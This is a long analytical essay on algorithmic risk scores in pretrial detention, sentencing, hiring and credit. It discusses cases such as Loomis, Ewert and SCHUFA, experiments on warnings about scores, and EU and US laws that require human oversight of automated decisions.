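Meehl intended this as a narrow exception. A broken leg is easy to verify, nearly settles the question, and happens too rarely for the formula to include it. Most reasons for departing from a score are much less decisive, and people who look for exceptions will find too many. Slobogin cites research in which adjusting scores made them less accurate.

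The example can still be turned into a usable rule. A decision-maker should override the score when she has information that the score leaves out, it is important enough to change the decision, and past overrides for the same kind of reason improved outcomes. The table applies this rule to the PSA. The first two reasons in the table are Slobogin's own examples of evidence that should be strong enough to overcome a score.

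| Reason for departing | Left out of the PSA? | Important enough? | Can the court check past overrides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has threatened to kill his wife if released | Yes | Yes, if the threat is credible | Rarely, if he stays in jail |
| He has a job and a car, and had neither when he missed court | Yes | Probably | Yes, by seeing whether such people return |
| He lives in another state | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if other judges release such people |
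| He has another charge pending | No | The score already counts it | Not needed |

Suppose a county thinks detention is justified only when a person's chance of missing court is above 40 percent. Over several years, its judges release 100 people who scored above that level, each because they had found work since missing an earlier hearing. If 28 of them miss court, the judges were right to make an exception for a new job. If 55 do, the judges should stop making that exception. The first result would be fairly good evidence, because its standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, but a similar rate among only 10 people would not be.

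Overrides that keep people in jail are much harder to check, because nobody sees what the person would have done if released. A court can learn something from how similar people behaved after other judges released them. It shouldn't wait for that evidence before acting on a credible death threat, which is close to a true broken-leg case. When the reason is weaker, such as a bad feeling about a defendant's attitude, the lack of any record of how such overrides turn out is a good argument for following the score.

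The rule is to record the reasons for overrides as well as count them. A minority of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seemed to do better by overriding the score, but they overrode it about as often as the other judges, so a count would not have identified them. A court that logged each reason could learn which reasons led to better decisions, even if it never had enough cases to evaluate each judge.

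### Slobogin's case for following the score

Slobogin thinks that, with rare exceptions, judges should detain someone before trial only if a validated tool rates that person high risk. The tool should be trained on local data and re-evaluated periodically, and it should both rank people well and give accurate probabilities. He thinks a tool that meets these conditions will probably outperform most judges, and perhaps all of them.

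Slobogin also expects this rule to free many people. In Melissa Hamilton's study of Cook County, the PSA rated only 7 percent of arrested people as high risk for missing court and 8 percent as high risk for violence. Judges, most of whom face elections, have reasons to detain many more. In Kentucky, the release rate rose sharply when judges began using a risk tool, then gradually fell back. He takes this as a sign that advising judges isn't enough, because they come to trust their own instincts more than the score.

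His figures from San Francisco show how much stricter people can be than the tool.

| Share of arrested people | PSA recommended detention | Probation department recommended detention | Judges detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 9% | 27% | 52% |
| Black | 17% | 43% | 65% |
| White | 24% | 39% | 58% |

The judges detained more people from every group than the PSA recommended, and the gap was widest for Black people, at 48 percentage points. Slobogin also reports that the city's release rate rose from 29 to 61 percent after the PSA came into use. That is hard to reconcile with judges detaining more than half of each group, unless the two sets of figures count release at different stages.

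Slobogin's argument supports release much better than it supports detention. He reasons that police need probable cause to arrest someone, which judges in one survey put at about 45 percent certainty on average, so the state should need close to that level of risk to keep a person in jail. He also cites a New Mexico study in which 71 percent of detentions would have been false alarms even if the courts had held only people with a score of 6. That implies a risk of about 29 percent, well below his standard.

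The scores for missed hearings come closer, since about half of the people with the highest score in New Mexico missed court. But Slobogin recommends cheaper remedies for that problem, such as reminders and help with transportation. A court could therefore adopt half of his rule and presume that people with low and middling scores should go home. A high score would be a reason to hold a careful hearing, but would not decide its outcome.

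The evidence on whether tools beat judges is also more mixed than he suggests. He relies on a review that found "overwhelming evidence" that structured assessments are more accurate than unstructured ones, but the Dane County formula did worse than the judge at sparing people needless bail.

### Groups, arrests and choices of value

The legal scholar Sonja Starr objects to judging individuals by group statistics in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014). A score describes how often people with similar characteristics reoffended, and that average leaves great uncertainty about any one person. She finds the practice especially objectionable when the characteristics include poverty or sex, because the state would then be punishing a person for belonging to a group.

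Slobogin answers that individual stories are a poor substitute for a score. A judge may treat a hard childhood as a reason for mercy or as a warning sign, and may find stories from middle-class defendants easier to understand. Judges also almost never have to explain a pretrial decision in writing, so a defendant can challenge a score's nine listed factors more easily than a judge's impression.

Every prediction relies on experience with other people. The psychiatrists in *Barefoot* claimed to describe one man, but they had never met him and reasoned from their beliefs about a type of person. But a person may still be entitled to have someone consider his circumstances, even if this makes predictions slightly worse. Calvin Alexander in Louisiana could have accepted that his score was statistically sound and still wanted the parole board to hear about his drug treatment.

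Starr also points out that a risk score doesn't show what a sentence would achieve. Suppose one man has a 50 percent chance of reoffending with or without an extra year in prison, while another has a 30 percent chance, which supervision would reduce to 10 percent. The first man has the higher score, but a judge would prevent more crime by ordering supervision for the second.

Bernard Harcourt, another legal scholar, explained in *Against Prediction* (2007) how arrest data can make a prediction seem to confirm itself. Two neighborhoods might each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom use drugs. If police arrest one user in five in the first neighborhood and one in ten in the second, they will make 20 arrests in the first and 10 in the second. A tool trained on these arrests would rate people in the first neighborhood as twice as risky, and later arrests would seem to confirm the rating. If police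 then moved more patrols there, the gap in arrests would grow although drug use hadn't changed, an effect Harcourt calls a ratchet.

Slobogin replies that the PSA reduces the problem because its criminal history factors count convictions rather than arrests. This helps with the facts that go into the score, although a pending charge can still add as many as 3 points. The problem remains in the outcomes the PSA predicts, since two of its three scales predict new arrests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies that predict missed hearings and other outcomes that depend less on where police patrol.

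Slobogin also relies on Hamilton's finding that PSA scores and legal factors largely explained why Cook County held 26.1 percent of Black people and 17.9 percent of white people before their first hearing. This is some evidence that officials used the scores without bias. It can't show that the scores were fair, because biased scores would explain the gap just as well. Slobogin concedes that a claim of disparity could remain if the factors themselves are a problem.

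In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter questions why institutions want scores. He found that officials often turned to strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrusted their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, standardized its cost-benefit analyses as powerful opponents challenged its projects. A number made a decision look impartial, even when someone had to choose what to count and how much each thing was worth.

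Porter's account fits the history of risk prediction, in which scores gained authority as psychiatrists lost it. The account is a reason to look for the choices behind a score, though it doesn't show that the score is inaccurate, since an institution can adopt a good method to protect itself. One such choice is Slobogin's own standard for detention, which he takes from the level of suspicion that police need for an arrest. He defends it openly, but no validation study could have shown that it was the right threshold.

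## Disclosure, warnings and challenge in court

A defendant in an American court can usually see his risk score and check the facts behind it, but he often can't see how the formula weighs those facts, and he can rarely make the state prove that the score predicts well. Wisconsin lets judges use a secret formula if they also receive written warnings about it, but in an experiment those warnings didn't change people's bail decisions. Challenges have been more effective where an institution had a legal duty to check its tools, or where someone could lose a job because of a score. Even those challenges took years and achieved less than readers would have gathered from the headlines.

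### State v. Loomis

The leading American case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

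The judge received a background report on Loomis with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment's three bars, each on a scale from 1 to 10, showed a high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still cited the scores as a factor in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and risk tools suggesting he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

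Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, because he couldn't check that the score was accurate, the score described a group instead of him, and the formula took his sex into account.

Loomis first objected that Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, keeps the way the tool weighs the facts a trade secret. He compared himself to a man whom a Florida judge had sentenced to death partly on the basis of a report that the man's lawyers never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought the comparison imperfect, because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as his own judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answer and use other evidence to argue that the score was inaccurate.

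But someone who finds a wrong answer also needs to know whether correcting it would change the score. The 21-year-old in the PSA example scored 4 for failure to appear and 5 for a new arrest. If his pending charge turns out to belong to another man, his lawyer can use the published table to work out that the new-arrest score falls to 3 and the failure-to-appear score stays the same. By contrast, if Loomis had shown that he had 8 earlier arrests instead of 12, neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether any of his three bars should be shorter.

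Secrecy also kept both sides from proving how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court accepted that taking sex into account makes predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex in sentencing him. It didn't rule on equal protection because Loomis hadn't raised that claim.

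The justices agreed with Loomis that the scores describe groups. They quoted the corrections department's example of a young, unemployed person, first arrested early in life, who had failed under supervision. That person would score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offense. The justices still thought a judge could learn something from such a score when considering it with everything else.

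### Considering a score without relying on it

The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They can't use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score also can't be the deciding factor in judging whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to reconcile with one use the court approved, diverting low-risk people from prison, because a judge who diverts someone has decided not to imprison him. The rules would make sense if a low score could help a defendant and a high one couldn't hurt him, but the court didn't describe them that way.

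Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The distinction is reasonable but almost impossible to enforce, because it depends on what the sentence would have been without the score. The sentencing judge said he would have given Loomis exactly the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this.

The judge may have been right that the score made no difference. Loomis had a long record, and his own lawyer said he wouldn't be challenging the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But a judge defending a sentence has a reason to say that a disputed score didn't affect it, and he may not know whether it did. In Dane County, researchers needed a randomized trial to learn how the PSA report changed decisions. If courts accept the judge's word, hardly any defendant will be able to show that a score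 lengthened his sentence.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but criticized her colleagues for deciding the case without understanding COMPAS. They had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked, and "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without giving a reason. Abrahamson wanted sentencing judges to explain on the record what they saw as the tool's strengths and weaknesses. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

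### The five warnings

Wisconsin responded to the remaining doubts by informing judges of them. Any background report with a COMPAS assessment must list the limits on the assessment's use and give five warnings. The warnings describe real problems, but a judge would need more information to correct for any of them.

| Warning | What a judge would need in order to act on it |
|---|---|
| The company has kept the weights secret | The weights, or an independent check of them |
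| Scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals | How many people with this score reoffended |
| Some studies question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk | The size of the error, and which scores it affects |
| The comparison group is national, and nobody has completed a Wisconsin validation study | Reoffending rates in Wisconsin for each score |
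| COMPAS was designed for corrections staff, not for sentencing | Which sentencing questions it can help answer |

A judge who reads the third warning before sentencing a Black defendant might reasonably think the score is too high, but she doesn't know whether to lower her estimate of his risk by 2 percentage points or by 20. She can't tell from the fourth warning whether to raise or lower her estimate, since Wisconsin's rates could be higher or lower than the national ones.

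The court expected the warnings to change, and said that if someone completed a Wisconsin study, reports should drop the fourth warning or explain the results. Explaining the results would be much more useful, because a judge could then learn how often people with a given score had reoffended.

### Testing the warnings

The court ordered the warnings without evidence that they would work. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested them on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants decided whether to grant bail in fifty past cases, and the researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years.

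According to a summary from Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the chance of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying who would reoffend. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings in plain language and added that the predictions weren't very accurate.

An estimate can change without changing the decision, as it did for the former jurors in Batastini's experiment. For example, someone who refuses bail whenever she estimates the risk at above 50 percent will still refuse it if a warning lowers her estimate from 70 to 60 percent.

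Participants had also first decided each case without the prediction, and may have felt bound by that answer. The researchers therefore ran a version in which participants saw the prediction from the start. The warnings still had no effect on bail decisions.

Telling participants how their earlier decisions had turned out, and paying them for correct ones, made a small difference that could easily have been due to chance. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice less often, but the effect was harmful because they became less likely to follow it when it was closer to the truth.

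Even a warning that made people distrust every prediction equally could make their decisions worse. If the tool is usually right, they would reject more correct predictions than wrong ones, like the weaker judge in the earlier example. To improve decisions, a warning would have to make people more suspicious of wrong predictions, and none of Wisconsin's five warnings identifies those.

In an earlier experiment, researchers tested only the warning about minority offenders. They asked 225 people, recruited online, to predict whether 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Participants were right 54.2 percent of the time without a COMPAS score, 51.0 percent with one, and 53.5 percent with a score and the warning. These differences could be due to chance. When asked how they had used the scores, none of the participants mentioned the warning.

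That experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the warning made people follow the scores less. The scores can influence people, though. In a follow-up, the researchers raised the displayed scores by up to 3 points for one group and lowered them by up to 3 for another. Participants' ratings of the same defendants averaged 5.96 with the raised scores and 3.88 with the lowered ones. The displayed scores differed by at most 6 points between the groups, so the 2.08-point difference in average ratings was at least a third as large.

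Neither experiment involved judges or sentencing, so Wisconsin's warnings may work better or worse in court than these results suggest. A judge who has read the same five warnings in hundreds of reports will probably stop noticing them. The better argument for keeping them is that defense lawyers can cite them as an official source when asking a judge to disregard a score.

### Ewert and the duty to check

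Judges in Wisconsin received a warning about COMPAS because the state had never completed a local study of it. Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the country's prison service had broken the law by failing to study its risk assessment tools.

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man, is serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), he challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. One of them was Static-99, the forerunner of Static-99R. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Officials had considered some of the results when deciding Ewert's security level, whether he could leave prison under escort, and whether to recommend him for parole.

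Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people. He couldn't say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or profound, because nobody had done the necessary research.

The outcome therefore depended on who had to resolve the uncertainty. An appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he hadn't shown that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, and Ewert could win without proving that the tools were biased. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to make its information about prisoners accurate, so the service had to find out whether they were. It had known about the concern since 2000 but had done no research, although research was feasible.

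His constitutional claims did require proof, and they failed because he couldn't show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk, or that the tools overestimated the risk these prisoners posed. The two dissenting judges would also have rejected his main claim. They read "information" in the law as facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, so in their view the service only had to record his test scores correctly.

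The Supreme Court declared that the service had broken the law. To keep using the tools, the service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and depending on the results it might have to change how it used them or stop. But the declaration didn't reverse any decision about Ewert, and he would have to challenge each one separately. The court also didn't restore the trial judge's order, which had barred the service from using the scores on him.

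Ewert had first complained in April 2000. The service told him it would ask an independent body for an opinion, but never obtained one. In 2005 it closed his complaint because a review was under way, and there was no evidence at trial that it had ever finished the research.

### The Houston teachers

Houston's teachers objected that they had no way to check their scores. Software from the company SAS compared the progress of each teacher's students with the progress it predicted, and rated the teacher on the difference. Courthouse News reports that the school district announced a goal of firing 85 percent of teachers rated ineffective. SAS kept its formula secret even from the district, so officials who wanted to dismiss a teacher couldn't check the score either.

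The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith described a conflict between a company's "understandable secrecy" and teachers' right to due process. A typing mistake or a software fault could produce a wrong score, and the teacher would have no way to find out. The district had also told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without recalculating everyone's, which might change their colleagues' results.

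Smith let the due process claim about secrecy go to trial but dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He also saw a way to protect teachers without forcing SAS to reveal anything. If a public employer can't explain a dismissal without exposing a company's secret, it can abandon the policy behind the dismissal.

The ruling didn't establish that the district had violated anyone's rights. The district settled before trial later that year, agreeing not to end teachers' contracts on the basis of scores that the teachers couldn't verify.

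Loomis and the teachers both faced a secret formula, but the teachers had a stronger case because a low score could be the reason for losing a job, while Loomis's judge could also point to his crimes and his record. An institution can therefore make a score harder to challenge by listing it among several reasons, even if the score has just as much influence. In some cases the other reasons will have decided the matter, but a person who sees only the list can't tell whether they did.

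### Rules of evidence

At an ordinary trial, Loomis could have asked the state to show that COMPAS was reliable before using it against him. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied in some form, the side offering an expert must show that it is probably true that her knowledge will help, her opinion rests on enough facts, her methods are reliable, and she applied them properly to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested a method, how often it is wrong, and whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it.

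All of these questions apply to risk scores. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin didn't consider the argument because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. In federal courts, Rule 1101 makes the same exception for sentencing and bail hearings.

The exception exists for practical reasons. Courts have to decide quickly whether to release people after arrest, and a sentencing judge wants to know more about a person's life than a trial would reveal. These hearings also have no jury that weak evidence might mislead. But the exception means that courts test risk scores least in the hearings where they use them most. The lack of a jury is also a doubtful reason, since most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city chose their overrides badly, which suggests that they had trouble recognizing a wrong score.

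Even where the rules do apply, a party might offer a program's output without calling an expert to explain it. The majority in *Barefoot v. Estelle* trusted cross-examination to expose bad predictions, but without an expert there is no one to cross-examine about the output. Under proposed Federal Rule 707, a party offering output without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

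One objection is that a party might take the rule as permission to leave out the expert, which would leave the other side with nobody to question. A second is that the exemption for simple instruments is hard to apply. A thermometer clearly qualifies. The PSA's points table is simpler than many thermometers, but its accuracy varies from one county to the next. A third objection is that judges can already exclude unreliable evidence.

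By November 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rule changes for the federal courts, had received no public comments on the proposal. By May 2026 it had more than 70, along with testimony from two hearings and letters from the Justice Department and the federal public defenders.

On May 7, 2026, the committee was due to consider whether to revise Rule 707, seek another round of comments or study it further. Its agenda proposed sending another rule on for final approval, but not Rule 707. Rule 707 therefore remains a proposal, and even a quick approval would not have brought it into force before December 2027. The rule also wouldn't have helped Loomis, because Rule 1101 would still exempt sentencing and bail hearings from it.

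### What a useful challenge needs

The errors a defendant can most easily correct are in the facts about him, and he needs to see those facts early enough to find a record that proves one wrong. He also needs the weights, or at least a new score calculated from the corrected facts. (European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but an explanation that leaves out the weights wouldn't let him do this calculation.)

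If a defendant thinks the tool predicts badly for everyone, or for people like him, validation data will help him more than the formula. ProPublica analyzed COMPAS scores for about 10,000 defendants in Broward County without access to the formula. It concluded that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk, a finding Northpointe disputes. A state could publish reoffending rates for each score and group without revealing anything the company considers secret.

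Secrecy may not protect much of value. Justice Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS. A state that can get similar accuracy from a public formula has little reason to buy a secret one.

Judges need help with the data too. The Wisconsin justices wrote that they couldn't evaluate the favorable and unfavorable studies of COMPAS they had cited. Loomis had an expert, David Thompson, but he testified only after the sentence. He told the judge that the court didn't know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. In Ewert's case, Stephen Hart similarly couldn't say how biased Canada's tools were. Without data, an expert can often only list what nobody knows. That lack of knowledge was enough for Ewert because the prison service had a duty to find out,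 but Loomis got only a list of warnings.

Even full disclosure is of little use without time to act on it. The PSA's formula is public, but a bail hearing in the mid-Atlantic city lasted less than five minutes, too short for a lawyer to question a validation study. A lawyer who received the report the day before might be able to point out that a pending charge belongs to someone else.

Courts could therefore separate the two kinds of challenge. A defendant would dispute the facts at his own hearing, while public defenders, with experts and access to the data, would challenge the tool in a single case on behalf of everyone it scores. That case would need a deadline, after which officials would have to stop using the tool if they hadn't tested it. Canada's prison service kept using its tools for the 18 years between Ewert's first complaint and the Supreme Court's ruling.

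## Legal duties to keep a human decision-maker

Lawmakers often require a person to make or review decisions that use automated scores, but a person who always agrees with the score can satisfy such a rule. European courts have responded by asking how much the score counted, and some newer laws specify what a reviewer must do. Even so, reviewers probably don't catch many errors. In a European Commission experiment, hiring and lending professionals didn't correct discriminatory advice.

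### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

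The word "solely" leaves a way around the ban, because a company can have an employee approve every result. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, cites a warning that such employees may rubber-stamp results because they lack the time, context or skills to do more. He adds that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a 2023 case against Uber. Uber said its staff had reviewed the software's fraud signals before it removed drivers from its app, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

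A company could also try to avoid the ban by leaving the decision to another business. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that estimate whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said the lenders made the decisions.

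In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU treated a credit score as a decision in itself when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the loan applicant, OQ, could not have obtained a full explanation from anyone. The credit agency SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have had no decision to explain, and the lender had made a decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

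The judges didn't say how strong the effect has to be. They relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. That finding shows that refusals went along with low scores, but the banks might have refused some of those people anyway because of their incomes. Still, a court can't run a randomized trial on every lender, and it is reasonable to infer strong influence from such a consistent pattern. The inference would be harder to justify for a lender that turned down 60 percent of low scorers.

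The same reasoning could apply to hiring software. If a recruiter in Europe reads only the highest-scoring applications, the vendor might be making automated decisions about the rest. The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* similarly thought a vendor could be acting as an employer's agent.

The ruling still allowed credit scoring, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions in Article 22. The German court had to decide whether national law provided one. It had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how businesses use scores, not how agencies calculate them.

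### What the company has to explain

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what a company has to tell someone about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it wouldn't be a concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result.

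Suppose the company tells a customer that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If one of the unpaid bills on her record belongs to someone else, she knows that correcting the error will change the outcome. Loomis couldn't tell whether correcting an error in his earlier arrests would change his. The customer still wouldn't know the weights, so she couldn't calculate the effect of any other correction.

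The ruling also limits trade secrecy. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't exempt trade secrets from disclosure in every case.

The applicant's right to this explanation comes from GDPR provisions on automated decisions. If a loan officer weighs a score together with other evidence, the decision may no longer count as automated, and the applicant could receive a less useful explanation.

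### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a ban with limited exceptions. National governments also resisted the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a compromise text from April 2026 that keeps the ban but makes the contract exception easier to use. A company could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A bank with plenty of loan officers could automate its lending decisions and involve a person only when an applicant asked for one.

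The governments settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament agrees on its own position. Article 22 stays as it is until the two sides adopt a new text.

### The EU AI Act

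The EU's AI Act of 2024 can apply to a score even when a person makes the final decision. It classes systems as high-risk based on their purpose, and the high-risk purposes include choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and estimating whether someone will reoffend. A points table like the PSA would be a borderline case. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, and the PSA's points came from statistical analysis, but people then rounded them.

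Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output ("automation bias" in the article's text).

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an employer, bank or agency that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system performs. The organisation must also tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by such a decision has the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, even if a human made it with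 the system's help.

An employer could meet most of these requirements without showing that its overseers catch any errors. A trained employee with full authority may still approve everything. Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak safeguard, since participants in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment didn't change their bail decisions after reading warnings about the tool. In a policy brief on the draft Act, Walter (2023) recommended testing whether human oversight prevents harm, and not relying on it where it doesn't.

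The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act on June 29, 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit tools, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Parliament and national governments had both backed these dates by April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so in practice it will probably be delayed too.

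### Whether adding a person ends the duties

Under some laws, an organization's duties end once a person takes part in the decision. This gives the organization a reason to add a person who does as little as the law allows.

| Rule | Does adding a person end the duties? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the person does more than make a token gesture | In force, with changes under negotiation |
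| EU AI Act | No | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| UK data law | Yes, if the involvement is "meaningful" | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Yes, if the person meets three conditions | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
| New York City hiring law | Yes, unless the score outweighs each other factor or overrules them | Enforced since July 2023, but weakly |
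| Colorado's 2024 AI law | No, if the score could alter the outcome | Postponed to June 30, 2026, and challenged in court |

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and organizations must consider how far the decision depends on profiling when they judge this. The Act also dropped the general ban on making important decisions this way. Organizations can now do so in most cases if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

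California's privacy regulations are more specific. The human reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A regulator could check the reviewer's authority from a job description, but would need records of what the reviewer read to check that they reviewed the output and the other information.

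California lawmakers have also tried to stop employers from relying on software alone to dismiss workers. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required employers relying mainly on software to have a person review the output and gather other relevant information. Lawmakers tried again in 2026 with the bill Mills describes, which had not become law as of her October 1 account. A ban on using AI "alone" has the same weakness as the word "solely" in Article 22. A manager who reads a score and signs a dismissal letter has technically taken part, so the duty to gather other evidence matters more than the ban.

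New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of their hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a score does this if the employer considers nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer is covered if it gives the score 40 percent of the weight and experience and an interview 30 percent each. If it lowers the score's weight to 30 percent and raises the other two to 35, it may no longer be covered.

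In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 New York employers for evidence that they were following the law, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how much weight the employer gives the score. A state audit published in December 2025 found that enforcement was weak. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

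Colorado's 2024 law avoided this problem by covering any AI output that could alter an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or health care. An employer couldn't have escaped it by adding a person to the process or giving the score slightly less weight. People who received an unfavorable decision could learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Business groups called the law vague. The legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026 while lawmakers discussed revisions. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block it.

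### Physicians as reviewers

Health insurance laws often specify who must make a denial. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and has barred insurers from using AI tools that base their conclusions only on group data. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to use independent judgment when denying care, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Federal officials have told private Medicare insurers that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending a patient's care. Families accuse UnitedHealth of using nH Predict's estimates in this way.

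A doctor's sign-off doesn't guarantee a careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the report was misleading and that its claims-review system sped up payments to doctors. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a law that required only a physician's signature would have allowed these rejections.

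In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from medical device rules if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images. The Food and Drug Administration said in 2022 that software giving a risk score for a specific disease didn't qualify either, though in January 2026 it relaxed its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation.

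This exemption depends on what clinicians can review, whether or not they review it or benefit from doing so. In the Jabbour experiment, a biased model made clinicians less accurate even when they saw explanations that should have exposed its bias.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others call for meaningful oversight, for instance by requiring explanations. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require, and he argues that most can't. People have trouble judging how accurate an algorithm is, and explanations often don't help.

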